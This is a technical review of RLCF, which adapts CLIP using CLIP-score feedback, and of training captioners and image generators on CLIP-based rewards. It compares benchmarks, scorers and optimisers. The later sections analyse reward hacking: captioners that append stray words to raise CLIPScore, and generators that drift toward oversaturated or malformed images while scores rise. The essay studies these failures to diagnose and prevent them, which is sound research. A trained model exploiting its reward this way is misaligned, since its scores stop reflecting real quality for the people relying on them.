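RLCF assumes that a scorer more accurate than the policy is available, and that this scorer ranks candidates correctly on the kind of image at hand (its domain fit). If RLCF's gains come mainly from the scorer's greater accuracy, CLIP feedback is chiefly a way to pass a larger model's knowledge to a smaller one. If they come mainly from the adaptation itself, a modest scorer should do nearly as well. Zhao and colleagues tested this by swapping the scorer. Other groups have since rerun RLCF on other models and images, with results ranging from large gains to clear losses.

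### Three scorers for one policy

The policy in this test was ViT-B/16 with the prompt CoOp learned from labelled ImageNet pictures. The table gives average accuracy on the four shifted ImageNet sets.

| Scorer | Scorer's own accuracy (%) | Policy after RLCF (%) | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| none (starting point) | – | 59.28 | – |
| CLIP-RN50×4 | 52.55 | 60.28 | 1.00 |
| CLIP-ViT-B/16 | 57.20 | 64.12 | 4.84 |
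| CLIP-ViT-L/14 | 69.97 | 70.34 | 11.06 |

Even the weakest scorer improved a policy more accurate than itself, so Zhao and colleagues call RLCF robust to the choice of scorer. With that scorer, however, RLCF did worse than TPT, which minimises entropy without a scorer and reached 62.84% from the same prompt.

RLCF with a scorer of the same architecture as the policy beat TPT by 1.3 points, but it took three training steps and TPT took one. When TPT also took three steps, it reached 60.13% on ImageNet-A and 66.76% on ImageNet-V2, compared with 61.66% and 67.04% for RLCF with this scorer. A scorer the same size as the policy therefore added little to what the policy could learn from its own confidence. About a third of the 11-point gain needed no scorer, and more than half required the larger CLIP.

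A result from Liang and colleagues supports the same conclusion. They replaced the entropy loss in their method, ReTA, with CLIPScore feedback from ViT-L/14 and took three steps per image, as RLCF does. This version beat RLCF, a quite different method with the same scorer, by only 0.36 points on average. They credit the larger model for the CLIPScore version's advantage over the entropy version.

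In captioning, unlike classification, a scorer can help substantially even if it is no larger than the model's own image encoder. When the scorer was ViT-B/16, the same model that supplied the captioner's image vectors, CLIPCap's CIDEr score on pictures of new objects rose from 54.6 to 62.0. The larger scorer raised it to 63.8, so the smaller one achieved four fifths of that gain. CapDec showed much the same pattern on these pictures. A CLIP classifier already compares the picture with every class, but a captioner never compares its finished sentence with the picture, which is probably why even a scorer of the same size gives it new information.

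### How a weaker scorer can help

It may seem odd that a scorer less accurate than the policy can improve it at all. Suppose that we train for so long that the policy always adopts the scorer's favourite among its own top three classes. Let $b$ be the share of images on which only the scorer's choice is right, and $a$ the share on which only the policy's is. Accuracy then changes by

$$b - a = \text{scorer's accuracy on the short list} - \text{policy's accuracy}$$

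because the images that both get right, or both get wrong, cancel out. Under hard training, then, the scorer must be more accurate than the policy, though only at choosing among three candidates.

A few small training steps change the policy's answer only where its top choices had similar probabilities. Suppose that out of 100 images, the policy alone is right on 15, the scorer alone on 10, and both on 45. Training until the policy always gives the scorer's answer would lower its accuracy from 60% to 55%. But policies tend to be less confident when they are wrong. If light training makes the policy adopt the scorer's answer on 8 of the 10 images where this helps and on 4 of the 15 where it hurts, accuracy rises to 64%. This could explain the one-point gain from the weakest scorer. If so, longer training with that scorer would eventually lower accuracy.

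### When the larger model is available anyway

RLCF's 70.34% is only 0.4 points higher than ViT-L/14 alone and 0.6 points higher than the simple ensemble of the two models. Part of that small lead comes from the labelled pictures used to train CoOp's prompt. With this prompt, RLCF scored 2.8 points higher than ViT-L/14 on ImageNet-V2, the set most like CoOp's training pictures, and 0.9 points higher on ImageNet-A, but 0.9 points lower on artistic renditions and 1.4 points lower on sketches.

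Tuning the image encoder gave the wider lead, 1.7 points, but the policy's extra views may account for some of it. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026) report in *What Drives Test-Time Adaptation for CLIP?* that ZERO, which takes a vote among the most confident views and trains nothing, raised ViT-B/16's accuracy from 57.20% to 60.93% on the same four sets. If voting helped ViT-L/14 half as much, its accuracy would be 71.8%, slightly above RLCF's 71.69%.

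For classification, then, RLCF is most useful to someone who can get scores from a larger model but cannot use that model for the final answer.

### A controlled comparison with a weak result for RLCF

Huang and colleagues built TTABC, a benchmark that runs more than 20 adaptation methods for CLIP in one code base. With ViT-B/16, RLCF did poorly:

| Method | Average of four shifted sets (%) |
|---|---|
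| unadapted | 57.20 |
| RLCF | 58.11 |
| TPT | 59.91 |
| ZERO | 60.93 |
| TPS | 63.01 |

TPS learns a small shift for each class's text vector. Zhao and colleagues had reported 68.33% for RLCF from the same starting prompt, ten points more than TTABC found.

A weaker scorer cannot explain the gap, because the benchmark's appendix lists the same scorer (ViT-L/14) and the same number of candidate classes (three) as the original. The optimiser settings seem to differ, however. TTABC's default for prompt tuning is one step of stochastic gradient descent (SGD) with a learning rate of 0.005, and the appendix lists exceptions for several methods but not for RLCF. RLCF originally took three steps of AdamW with a learning rate of 0.007.

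The number of steps explains little of the difference in RLCF's gains between the two sets of tests. In Zhao and colleagues' tests, a single step starting from CoOp's prompt raised accuracy by 13.4 points on ImageNet-A and 5.4 points on ImageNet-V2. In TTABC, RLCF gained 1.2 and 0.6 points on the same datasets.

The optimiser is a likelier cause. For a parameter with gradient $g$ and learning rate $\eta$, the first step is about

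$$\text{SGD: } -\eta\,g \qquad\qquad \text{AdamW: } -\eta\,\frac{g}{|g|}$$

if we leave out AdamW's small weight decay. RLCF's gradient is proportional to the differences between CLIPScores, which are often only a few hundredths. Under SGD, small differences produce small steps, whereas AdamW moves each parameter by about the same amount however small the gradient is. Huang and colleagues' tests of the learning rate fit this explanation. TPT scored 52.03% on ImageNet-A at the default rate and 49.07% at a tenth of it, and RLCF's score was 49.11%. RLCF in TTABC thus looks like a method that had barely begun to learn. Rerunning it with AdamW would settle the matter.

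The same doubt applies to another result from Huang and colleagues, who compared several training objectives on the same views and found entropy minimisation the strongest and most stable, ahead of the CLIP reward. If all the objectives shared one optimiser and learning rate, the comparison favoured those with larger gradients. The doubt applies less to their broader conclusion that the form of the signal matters less than how well it tracks correct answers, and that the number and quality of views matter more than heavy optimisation. Using more views raised TPT's accuracy by 3.8 points with a single optimisation step.

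### Stronger policies got worse

*The Illusion of Progress?* (Sheng, Liang and colleagues, 2025) reports a separate benchmark that kept each method's recommended settings. With the small ResNet-50 version of CLIP, RLCF averaged 44.17% on the four shifted sets, compared with 43.83% for TPT and 40.70% for the unadapted model. In TTABC, RLCF scored lower than TPT on the same model, at 41.54% to 42.74%. This is further evidence that TTABC's settings lowered RLCF's score.

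Sheng and colleagues also tried stronger starting policies. MaPLe is a version of CLIP whose image and text prompts have been tuned on labelled data. SigLIP is a similar model trained with a different objective. The table gives average accuracy on ten specialised datasets, whose subjects include car models, flowers, textures and satellite images.

| Policy | Before (%) | TPT (%) | RLCF (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
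| CLIP ResNet-50 | 55.84 | 57.80 | 57.07 |
| CLIP ResNet-50 with CoOp's prompt | 56.20 | 57.12 | 58.34 |
| MaPLe (ViT-B/16) | 64.63 | 65.29 | 62.95 |
| SigLIP (ViT-B/16) | 73.89 | 74.12 | 68.94 |

RLCF helped the two weaker policies and harmed the two stronger ones, as we should expect if the scorer has to be more accurate than the policy. Even a large CLIP may not be more accurate than SigLIP on these ten datasets. *Realistic Test-Time Adaptation of Vision-Language Models* (2025) reports the accuracies of several CLIP models on the same datasets. The strongest matches ViT-L/14's accuracy on ImageNet but averages 72.5% on the ten datasets, below SigLIP's 73.9%.

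A weak scorer cannot fully explain these drops in accuracy if the scorer was ViT-L/14, as in the original RLCF work. ViT-L/14 is more accurate than MaPLe on average and far more accurate than SigLIP on ImageNet-A (68.8% against 45.1%), yet RLCF still lowered SigLIP's accuracy there to 42.2%. Learning rates chosen for CLIP may be wrong for SigLIP, whose scores come from a different training objective. The results show that RLCF with its recommended settings can make a good policy worse, but not how much of the harm came from the scorer.

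### A scorer that ranks the wrong class first

Radford and colleagues found CLIP weak on satellite images, so these are an obvious place to look for poor domain fit. Suppose one such image shows a river, the policy correctly gives "river" the highest probability, and the scorer gives "highway" a CLIPScore of 0.70, "river" 0.60 and "forest" 0.50. The rewards are then +0.10, 0 and −0.10. Plain gradient steps, added directly to the softmax inputs, change the probabilities as follows.

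| Class | Probability at start | After 1 step | After 3 steps | After 10 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| river (correct) | 0.500 | 0.484 | 0.449 | 0.308 |
| highway | 0.400 | 0.428 | 0.485 | 0.669 |
| forest | 0.100 | 0.088 | 0.067 | 0.023 |

After three steps the policy has lost the right answer, which entropy minimisation would have strengthened. A wrong class $w$ overtakes the right class $r$ after $n$ steps if

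$$n\,(S_w - S_r) > \log\frac{p_r}{p_w}$$

where $S$ stands for the CLIPScores and $p$ for the starting probabilities. With three steps and a gap of 0.10, "river" survives only if it starts at least 1.35 times as probable as "highway". Taking few steps protects confident answers, but a policy on unfamiliar images has fewer of those.

### GRPO-TTA and the satellite results

Li and colleagues report what looks like a real case of this. When they reran RLCF on ten specialised datasets, it averaged 66.01% accuracy, against 64.59% for unadapted CLIP. But on EuroSAT, a set of satellite images showing ten types of land use, RLCF scored 45.15% and unadapted CLIP scored 50.42%.

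The two figures probably come from different prompts, which would make the comparison misleading. The figures for unadapted CLIP are identical to those Shu and colleagues published for an average over 80 prompts. Shu and colleagues also measured 42.01% on EuroSAT and 63.58% on average with the single phrase "a photo of a", which RLCF starts from. RLCF gained 3.1 points on EuroSAT and 2.4 on average against that baseline. Li and colleagues say they use several prompts, and if their RLCF run also used them, the drop would be real. But their RLCF results on ImageNet-A and ImageNet-V2 match Zhao and colleagues' one-step results to two decimal places, which suggests they kept the original set-up.

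In TTABC, RLCF raised EuroSAT accuracy from 42.02% to 42.38% with the same prompt. Sheng and colleagues found gains of 3.6 and 4.0 points for their two ResNet-50 policies. The only clear loss was for MaPLe, whose accuracy fell from 50.38% to 42.90% with RLCF and to 48.26% with TPT. RLCF has therefore mostly helped on satellite images, but it harmed a policy that was already fairly good at them.

Li and colleagues ran these tests to introduce GRPO-TTA, which keeps RLCF's views and confidence filter but replaces the learning rule. It takes the top four classes for each view, turns their scores into probabilities with a softmax over those four alone, and updates the image encoder once with GRPO. It sets the KL penalty to zero, because they fear that a reference model would dominate the update. The reward for candidate $i$ is

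$$r_i = 2.5\,\max(\cos_i, 0) + \lambda\,\big|\cos_i - \overline{\cos}\big|$$

where $\overline{\cos}$ is the average cosine of the candidates and $\lambda$ is 1. The first term is CLIPScore. The second, the dispersion reward, is largest for candidates whose cosines lie far from the average in either direction.

Suppose three candidates have cosines of 0.28, 0.24 and 0.20. CLIPScore alone gives them advantages of 1.22, 0 and −1.22. Adding the dispersion reward changes these to 1.35, −0.32 and −1.03, which reinforces the top candidate more strongly and slightly penalizes the second. This helps if the scorer ranks the right candidate first, but if it wrongly ranks "highway" above "river", the dispersion reward strengthens the mistake. GRPO adds to the risk when two land types get nearly the same score, because dividing by the standard deviation magnifies small differences.

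GRPO-TTA averaged 70.45% on the ten datasets. On the four shifted ImageNet sets it averaged 70.73%, compared with 69.62% for RLCF as run by Li and colleagues. The paper doesn't identify the model that did the scoring, so it is unclear what these results imply about scorers. Its formulas use the vectors of the model being adapted. If the code does the same, the class that the policy ranks first for a view always gets the highest CLIPScore, and the method is a form of self-training that needs no outside knowledge.

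The results make this doubtful, and it seems more likely that GRPO-TTA also used a larger CLIP as its scorer. Without the dispersion reward, GRPO-TTA scored 71.63% on ImageNet-A, nearly the same as RLCF's 71.23% with the larger scorer. Entropy minimisation, which relies on the policy alone, reached only about 62% when Zhao and colleagues tuned the same encoder. If GRPO-TTA did not use a larger CLIP, its result would be the strongest evidence so far that CLIP feedback works without a more knowledgeable scorer, so the code is worth checking.

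Its lead of 4.4 points over RLCF on the ten datasets is also hard to interpret. Nearly a third of that lead comes from EuroSAT, where averaging over 80 prompts alone adds 8.4 points to unadapted CLIP's score.

### Knowing the pictures but not the words

The effect of prompts on EuroSAT suggests that CLIP's trouble with unfamiliar domains comes partly from the text. *BaFTA* (2024) makes this point with figures that Radford and colleagues had published for ViT-B/16. On one dataset, classifying images by comparing them with class names gave 54.1% accuracy, while a linear classifier, a simple model trained on labelled examples of CLIP's image vectors, gave 97.1%. The image vectors therefore contained information that the comparison with class names missed.

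This is a problem for CLIPScore as a reward, since it depends on that match between picture and words. It also means a larger scorer is not the only remedy. TDA, which stores the vectors of confident earlier images and compares new ones with them, reached 54.14% on EuroSAT in TTABC using only ViT-B/16. RLCF, with ViT-L/14 as its scorer, reached 42.38%. Even allowing for RLCF's weak settings, a stream of unlabelled images from the right domain can evidently replace some of the knowledge a scorer would need.

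The same weakness appears in another kind of model on medical images. *When Does RL Help Medical VLMs?* (Jeddi, Shaban et al., 2026) tested Qwen2.5-VL, a VLM that answers in text, on twelve medical image tasks. On pictures of blood cells, a linear classifier trained on the model's image features was right 96.2% of the time, but the model itself was right 13.2% of the time when it had to choose the answer from a list. A version trained further on medical examples scored 76.0%, although its image features were no better for this task.

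Their experiments with reinforcement learning used the correct labels as the reward instead of CLIP. No CLIP scorer can be more accurate than those labels, so the experiments test the best case for a scorer. Even so, reinforcement learning worked well only when the model already produced the right answer in some of 16 attempts, and it made such answers more frequent. When the images were of a very different type from those in training, it changed accuracy little and sometimes made correct answers rarer among the 16 attempts. A good scorer is therefore not enough if the model rarely proposes the right answer, so in RLCF the correct class has to be on the short list.

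One remedy for poor domain fit is a scorer trained on that domain. Specialised versions of CLIP exist, such as RemoteCLIP for satellite and aerial images and BiomedCLIP for medical ones, but none of these RLCF experiments used one. For classification, such a scorer would raise the availability problem again, because anyone who had it could use it directly to classify the images. It would make more sense for writing medical reports or describing satellite images, because the policy has to generate text, which CLIP cannot do.

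### Checking a scorer before use

Jeddi and colleagues recommend testing the model on a small labelled set before any reinforcement learning, to measure how often the right answer appears among several attempts. If that share is too low, they recommend first training the model on examples from the domain. They followed this advice by starting with a medical model that already had such training. Reinforcement learning on 8,000 questions raised its average on six medical benchmarks from 62.2% to 64.9%.

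For a CLIP reward, we can add a check of the scorer. The user takes $N$ labelled images, lets the scorer choose from the policy's top three classes, and counts the images on which only the scorer is right ($B$) and those on which only the policy is ($A$). The estimated gain under hard training, with its standard error, is

$$\frac{B - A}{N} \;\pm\; \frac{1}{N}\sqrt{A + B - \frac{(B-A)^2}{N}}$$

With 200 images, $B = 28$ and $A = 12$, the estimated gain is 8 points with a standard error of about 3, which is enough to justify trying the scorer. Detecting smaller gains takes far more labels. If exactly one of the two models is right on a fifth of the images, it takes about 2,800 labeled images to distinguish RLCF's 1.7-point lead over its scorer from zero with reasonable confidence.

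Without labels, the user can learn less but can still measure how often the scorer and policy choose different classes. The share of images on which they differ limits how much the feedback can raise or lower accuracy. If they differ on 3% of images, a larger scorer is hardly worth loading. But agreement does not show that either is right, because two CLIP models may make the same mistakes.

A scorer's confidence is another clue to whether it fits the task. Huang and colleagues found a correlation of −0.93 between CLIP's average entropy on a batch of images and its accuracy on that batch, so high entropy, which means low confidence, is a reason for caution. Low entropy is weaker evidence that the scorer is accurate, since it can be confidently wrong about images unlike any it has seen.

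A decisive experiment would vary the scorer's size and its knowledge of the domain separately. The same policy could be trained in separate runs with a general CLIP of its own size, a larger general CLIP and a specialised CLIP of its own size, on both everyday photographs and satellite images. Each run would need the same prompts and views, and a learning rate tuned for its own objective. The larger model should also be tested as a classifier on the same 64 views. If the policy did better on satellite images with the smaller specialised scorer than with the larger general one, knowledge of the domain would matter more than size. If RLCF still beat the larger model when both had the same views, the feedback would be doing more than transferring that model's knowledge.

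## What happens to captions and images trained hard on CLIP-based scores

Ordinary training runs much longer than RLCF's few steps per input, and the theory of over-optimisation predicts that a frozen CLIP score will then keep rising while quality falls. Experiments with captioners and image generators show that this happens, sometimes quickly, but also that part of the gain in score can reflect better quality.

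### Captioners trained on CLIPScore

Captioners usually learn first by imitating human captions, then by reinforcement learning with CIDEr, which measures overlap with human captions, as the reward. Human captions in COCO mostly name the most obvious objects in a picture, so captioners trained this way do the same. *Fine-grained Image Captioning with CLIP Reward* (Cho, Yoon and colleagues, 2022) used CLIPScore as the reward instead. CLIPScore compares the caption with the picture, so it can reward a correct detail that no human caption mentions.

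The captioner trained by imitation for 15 epochs (passes through the training set), then with REINFORCE for 25 more epochs using one of several rewards. Beam search generated the caption to be rewarded, and the baseline was the score of the caption the model produces by taking the most probable word at every step.

| Training after imitation | CLIPScore | CIDEr | Retrieval, Recall@1 (%) | Background words recalled (%) | Relation words recalled (%) |
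|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0.758 | 110.3 | 21.8 | 11.6 | 19.8 |
| CIDEr | 0.759 | 124.9 | 20.9 | 13.1 | 22.4 |
| CLIPScore | 0.860 | 11.2 | 42.5 | 20.8 | 24.9 |
| CIDEr and CLIPScore | 0.772 | 124.6 | 24.4 | 13.0 | 21.7 |
| CLIPScore and grammar | 0.793 | 71.0 | 35.8 | 21.8 | 27.5 |
| (human captions) | – | – | 29.5 | – | – |

A model trained on CLIPScore alone scored 0.860 on CLIPScore and 11.2 on CIDEr, while one trained on CIDEr scored 0.759 and 124.9. The CLIPScore-trained model's captions were plainly defective, although low CIDEr alone does not prove this, because adding correct details can also reduce a caption's overlap with the reference captions. For a photograph of planes outside an airport window, its caption correctly mentioned fog, which the CIDEr-trained model's caption left out, but ended with "terminal window motion position area motionn".

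The retrieval column gives the percentage of captions from which a CLIP model could find the right picture. Captions from the model trained on CLIPScore did better (42.5%) than human-written captions for the same pictures (29.5%). This is weaker evidence than it looks, because the same CLIP model searched for the pictures and computed the CLIPScores in the table. A captioner could do well on both measures by using words that only CLIP connects with a picture.

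The last two columns are a more independent check. For each of 1,000 pictures, Cho and colleagues asked five people to describe the background, the objects and the relations between objects, then counted how many of those words each model's captions contained. The figure for backgrounds was 13.1% after training on CIDEr and 20.8% after training on CLIPScore. This measure favours long captions because extra words cannot lower it. But the captioner in the fifth row, whose published examples are short and grammatical, did at least as well on backgrounds and relations, so some of the gain in detail was real.

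### The grammar reward

CLIP's training explains the stray words. To pick out the right caption from a batch of captions for other pictures, it is usually enough to recognise which things a caption names, whatever their order. Cho and colleagues therefore taught CLIP to recognise bad grammar. They took human captions and damaged them by repeating, removing, inserting, swapping or shuffling words. They then added a small network to CLIP's text encoder and trained both to tell the originals from the damaged copies, while keeping the image encoder fixed. The network's output $g(c)$ is the probability that caption $c$ is grammatical, and the new reward is

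$$R = 2 \times \text{CLIPScore} + g(c)$$

Suppose a caption ending in stray words has a CLIPScore of 0.86 and a $g$ of 0.1, while a clean caption has 0.79 and 0.9. The clean caption gets the higher reward, 2.48 against 1.82. CLIPScores differ so little between reasonable captions that the grammar term determines most comparisons between a clean caption and a garbled one.

With this reward, CIDEr recovered from 11.2 to 71.0. The new captioner kept only a third of the plain reward's gain in CLIPScore over the CIDEr-trained captioner, but more than two thirds of its gain in retrieval. So much of the extra CLIPScore under the plain reward seems to have come from words that did little to identify the picture. Using CIDEr and CLIPScore together as the reward also prevented the collapse, but it needs human captions for every training picture and barely improved retrieval.

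Cho and colleagues also asked people to compare captions for 50 pictures, with ten votes on each pair. Overall, the captioner trained with the grammar reward won 51.0% of votes and the one trained on CIDEr won 30.8%, with the rest being ties. The figures were 49.0% and 41.8% when the grammar-reward captioner was compared with one trained only by imitation. That second lead was 36 of 500 votes, which could be chance, and the two captioners tied on relations between objects. The test left out the captioner trained on CLIPScore alone, so it supports only the repaired scorer.

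### Why RLCF did not produce stray words

Moratelli, Cornia and colleagues later confirmed the collapse in *Fluent and Accurate Image Captioning with a Self-Trained Reward Model* (2024). They trained captioners with three different image encoders, using CLIPScore alone as the reward, and CIDEr ended between 1.1 and 3.1. With one of these encoders, captions averaged 11.2 repeated words, compared with 1.4 after training on CIDEr. The researchers also report that the captioner began to exploit the score "within a few steps".

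RLCF used the same reward and improved CIDEr. Zhao and colleagues credit their beam search and average baseline, but these cannot be the whole explanation. Cho and colleagues also used beam search. Moratelli and colleagues call the combination a classical choice and seem to have used it themselves, yet their captioners collapsed.

The remaining differences are the amount of training and the part of the model that was trained. Cho and colleagues trained the network that generates the words, making 25 passes through COCO's roughly 110,000 training pictures. Zhao and colleagues took four steps per picture and changed only the projector that feeds a frozen language model. As long as that model stays fluent, nearly all the captions that beam search produces are grammatical, so CLIP ranks them by content alone. In one example, the best caption changed from people standing around in the snow to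 people playing ice hockey. If training changes the language model itself, beam search soon starts to produce garbled captions too, and CLIP's score does not penalize their bad grammar.

The phrase "within a few steps" suggests that limiting the number of steps may not be enough protection unless the language model is also frozen. Freezing the model may not be enough if training runs for long, because the projector might learn to produce inputs that make a fluent model write nonsense. Running RLCF for thousands of steps without resetting would test whether freezing the model is enough on its own.

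### Scorers for generated images

For images, CLIPScore is one of several scorers that researchers use, and three of the others build on CLIP. HPSv2 and PickScore are versions of CLIP trained further on people's choices between generated images. They still score an image by how close its vector is to the vector of the text prompt. *ReCAST*, a 2026 paper on training image generators, computes HPSv2 as the plain cosine between the two vectors. The third, the aesthetic score, comes from a small network that predicts from CLIP's image vector how attractive people would find the picture, on a scale from 1 to 10.

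The aesthetic score does not depend on the prompt. *Density-Aware Reward Scaling* (2026) points out that training on it alone can favour attractive images that stray from the prompt, so it combines the score with a minimum CLIP similarity. HPSv2 and PickScore have an advantage over CLIPScore because they were trained on judgments of the kind of output the generator produces, but they also stay frozen while the generator trains.

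Papers on image generators often report CLIPScore as the plain cosine, without the factor of 2.5, so the figures below are near 0.3 rather than 0.8.

### How to train a generator on a score

Most image generators start from random noise and turn it into a picture over a series of steps. Let $x_T$ be the noise, $x_0$ the finished picture and $c$ the prompt. DDPO, a method from 2023, treats this series as a sequence of actions with a single reward at the end. If each step adds a little random noise, then the next image $x_{t-1}$ has a known probability given the current one, and REINFORCE applies:

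$$\mathbb{E}\left[R(x_0, c)\,\sum_{t=1}^{T} \nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(x_{t-1} \mid x_t, c)\right]$$

A high reward makes every step that led to the picture more probable, including steps that contributed nothing to its quality.

Many newer generators, such as FLUX, follow a fixed path from the starting noise to the picture, so their steps have no probabilities to adjust. Flow-GRPO and DanceGRPO, both from 2025, solve this by adding random noise at each step and correcting the path so that the overall distribution of pictures stays the same. They then make several pictures for each prompt and use GRPO's advantages, which compare each picture with the others made for that prompt.

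DRaFT, another method from 2023, works differently. CLIP and the scorers built on it are neural networks, so calculus can pass through them, and DRaFT follows the reward's gradient back through the picture to the generator's parameters:

$$\nabla_\theta R = \frac{\partial R}{\partial x_0}\,\frac{\partial x_0}{\partial \theta}$$

DDPO gets one number per picture from the scorer. For a colour picture of 512 by 512 pixels, DRaFT gets about 786,000, one for each pixel's red, green and blue values, showing how the score would respond to a small change in that value. This makes learning faster, but it also leads more directly to the scorer's errors. In *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning*, Hong, Kao and colleagues (2026) cite earlier researchers who suspected that this makes such methods more prone to reward hacking. They also note that DRaFT's developers saw a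 loss of variety and visual patterns specific to each reward. Policy gradients are not safe either, since they led to most of the failures described below.

### Each reward improves its own kind of measure

Hong and colleagues trained Janus-Pro, a model that generates a picture piece by piece much as a language model writes a sentence, in four reward settings:

- HPS, which is HPSv2 and the only one of their scorers that builds on CLIP
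- GDino, an object detector that checks whether the requested objects are present
- ORM, a generative VLM judge trained to decide whether a picture matches its prompt
- HPS and GDino together

Training ran for about 3,000 steps, and eight measures of quality were tracked. In each setting, training mainly improved the measures closest to its own reward. HPS training raised HPS and the aesthetic score, but the pictures matched their prompts less well. Training on GDino or ORM did the reverse. In the HPS run, the measures began to collapse soon after step 1,200.

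The pictures changed in matching ways. HPS produced vivid colours that became oversaturated and unrealistic, while GDino and ORM produced simple scenes with centred objects. All four settings produced malformed objects, such as bent tennis rackets, duplicated limbs and a human body merged with a bear's head.

The decline was uneven, though. Hong and colleagues also had GPT-4o, a generative VLM judge that was not used in training, rate pictures from two sizes of Janus-Pro. Higher ratings are better.

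| Reward | Small model: match to prompt | Small model: realism | Small model: aesthetics | Large model: match to prompt | Large model: realism | Large model: aesthetics |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| untrained | 0.242 | 0.355 | 0.379 | 0.434 | 0.547 | 0.553 |
| HPS | 0.296 | 0.452 | 0.612 | 0.416 | 0.475 | 0.653 |
| GDino | 0.291 | 0.410 | 0.440 | 0.445 | 0.517 | 0.544 |
| ORM | 0.321 | 0.475 | 0.506 | 0.442 | 0.580 | 0.598 |
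| HPS and GDino | 0.319 | 0.481 | 0.596 | 0.478 | 0.570 | 0.676 |

By this judge's ratings, every reward made the small model's pictures more attractive, more realistic and more faithful to the prompt. HPS made the large model's pictures more attractive but less realistic and slightly less faithful. HPS and GDino together improved both models on all three measures. That is a better result than Hong and colleagues suggest when they describe a partial remedy, although the malformed objects remained.

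Reward hacking is not limited to scorers built on CLIP. Liang, Zhang and Yang (2026) saw similar changes in *Explicit Critic Guidance for Aligning Diffusion Models*, where they trained two versions of Stable Diffusion with several methods. Training on human preference scores made the pictures converge on a few styles, colours and layouts. Rewards from programs that check a picture's contents usually did worse, because the right objects appeared but the backgrounds became simple or vanished.

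### Weak generators gain and strong ones lose

The difference between the two sizes of Janus-Pro fits a wider pattern. In *Power Reinforcement Post-Training of Text-to-Image Models with Super-Linear Advantage Shaping*, Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026) used DanceGRPO to train two generators on a mixture of HPSv2.1 and CLIPScore. They tested both on GenEval, which checks whether a picture contains the right objects in the right numbers, colours and positions. Stable Diffusion 1.4, a small model from 2022, improved from 0.42 to 0.51. FLUX.1 Dev, which is about 13 times as large, fell from 0.66 to 0.54. Its counting score fell from 0.74 to 0.52.

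The FLUX run also shows that CLIPScore can miss a decline in how well images match their prompts, which it is supposed to measure. CLIPScore was one of the two rewards. It stayed about level during training and the other reward rose, while the model became clearly worse at producing what GenEval's prompts described.

An even stronger generator, the 32-billion-parameter FLUX.2-dev, lost more quality. In *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards*, Ban, Hsu and colleagues (2026) trained it on a published recipe that combines PickScore, HPSv2 and CLIPScore, with two further rewards in some stages. A generative VLM judge compared its pictures with those of the untrained model on 1,000 prompts. The best of five checkpoints won only 29% of the comparisons. A version trained on PickScore alone won 46% according to one judge and 52% according to another,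 so training had gained little or nothing. The reward kept rising during such runs, while quality soon levelled off and then declined.

The likely reason is the same as for RLCF, where stronger policies also gained less or became worse. A weak generator's pictures differ in obvious ways, so even a rough scorer can rank a recognisable dog above a smudge. A strong generator's pictures for one prompt are all competent, and the real differences between them are small compared with the scorer's errors, so which picture scores highest depends mostly on those errors.

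These comparisons involve only a few generators, and Sun and colleagues weighted the two rewards differently for FLUX.1 Dev and Stable Diffusion. They also trained on public prompts, whereas DanceGRPO's developers used a carefully chosen private set, so the fall to 0.54 may not occur in the original set-up.

### How GRPO magnifies tiny differences in score

GRPO divides by the group's standard deviation, which makes the problem worse for a strong generator. Two pictures that score 0.300 and 0.302 get advantages of −1 and +1, the same as two that score 0.2 and 0.4.

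This matters more for CLIP than for many other rewards because CLIP's scores lie close together. *ReCAST* explains that CLIP's image vectors and text vectors lie in separate regions of their shared space, so the cosines between them fall within a narrow positive band. Images made for the same prompt have similar content, which narrows the band further.

To see what this does, suppose that the scorer's errors have a standard deviation of 0.002. In one group of pictures, real quality varies with a standard deviation of 0.02 on the scorer's scale. In another it varies by 0.001. If errors and quality are independent, the share of the variation in scores that reflects real quality is

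$$\frac{0.02^2}{0.02^2 + 0.002^2} = 99\% \qquad \text{and} \qquad \frac{0.001^2}{0.001^2 + 0.002^2} = 20\%$$

GRPO gives both groups advantages of the same size because it divides by the standard deviation of each group's rewards. Without this division, the second group's advantages would be about nine times smaller than the first's and would have little effect on training.

Scoring errors do harm when they always point the same way. Purely random errors would largely cancel out over many groups and only slow training. Suppose HPS gives slightly higher scores to pictures with stronger colours. In a group of equally good pictures, colour alone decides the order, and dividing by the group's standard deviation turns a score difference of 0.002 into a full-sized push towards stronger colours. A strong generator produces many such groups.

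Sun and colleagues do more than leave out this division. They also make large differences count more than in proportion. If $\Delta r$ is the gap between a picture's score and the group average, the advantage becomes

$$A = \text{sign}(\Delta r)\,|\Delta r|^{1+\gamma}$$

where $\gamma$ is a positive number. With $\gamma = 1$, a gap that is ten times as large counts a hundred times as much. They call this super-linear advantage shaping (SLAS). To keep the overall size of the updates stable, they divide by the standard deviation of the whole batch, which covers many prompts, instead of that of each group.

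| Generator | Untrained, GenEval | DanceGRPO | SLAS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.4 | 0.42 | 0.51 | 0.53 |
| FLUX.1 Dev | 0.66 | 0.54 | 0.67 |

SLAS used the same rewards and prevented the fall in FLUX's score, so the way DanceGRPO handled those rewards caused much of the damage. But SLAS improved on the untrained FLUX by only 0.01. On a second benchmark with long prompts, it scored 68.3, above DanceGRPO's 65.7 but below the untrained model's 69.2. Sun and colleagues think this happened because the training prompts were mostly short.

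SLAS also relies on large score differences being trustworthy. In one of Hong and colleagues' examples, HPS gave a clean picture 0.227 and a malformed one 0.290 for the prompt "a photo of a handbag left of a toaster". That gap is large for HPS, so SLAS would reinforce the malformed picture especially strongly.

### Too much training, or a score that never measured the quality

Less training would reduce some of these failures, because the score tracks quality among the generator's ordinary outputs and goes wrong only at the extremes. It would not fix failures where the score never tracked the relevant quality. The two kinds need different remedies, so it helps to tell them apart.

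Malformed objects belong to the second kind. Hong and colleagues collected 202 pairs of pictures, each matching a clean picture with one that had visible artifacts, such as distorted or merged objects. HPS gave the clean picture the higher score in 108 pairs, or 53%. Random guessing would give about 101, plus or minus 7, so HPS was no better than chance. The aesthetic score was higher for the clean picture in only 84 pairs, or 42%, which suggests that it slightly favors malformed pictures.

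Hard optimisation may have added few of these artifacts. In the supplement to their paper, Hong and colleagues report a separate measure of whether pictures look physically plausible. Training on HPS lowered it only from 0.764 to 0.757 for the small Janus-Pro and from 0.869 to 0.854 for the large one. Many of the malformed objects were probably there before training, and training on HPS did not push the generator to remove them. Stopping earlier would not remove them either, but adding a score that detects artifacts might help, and Hong and colleagues built one.

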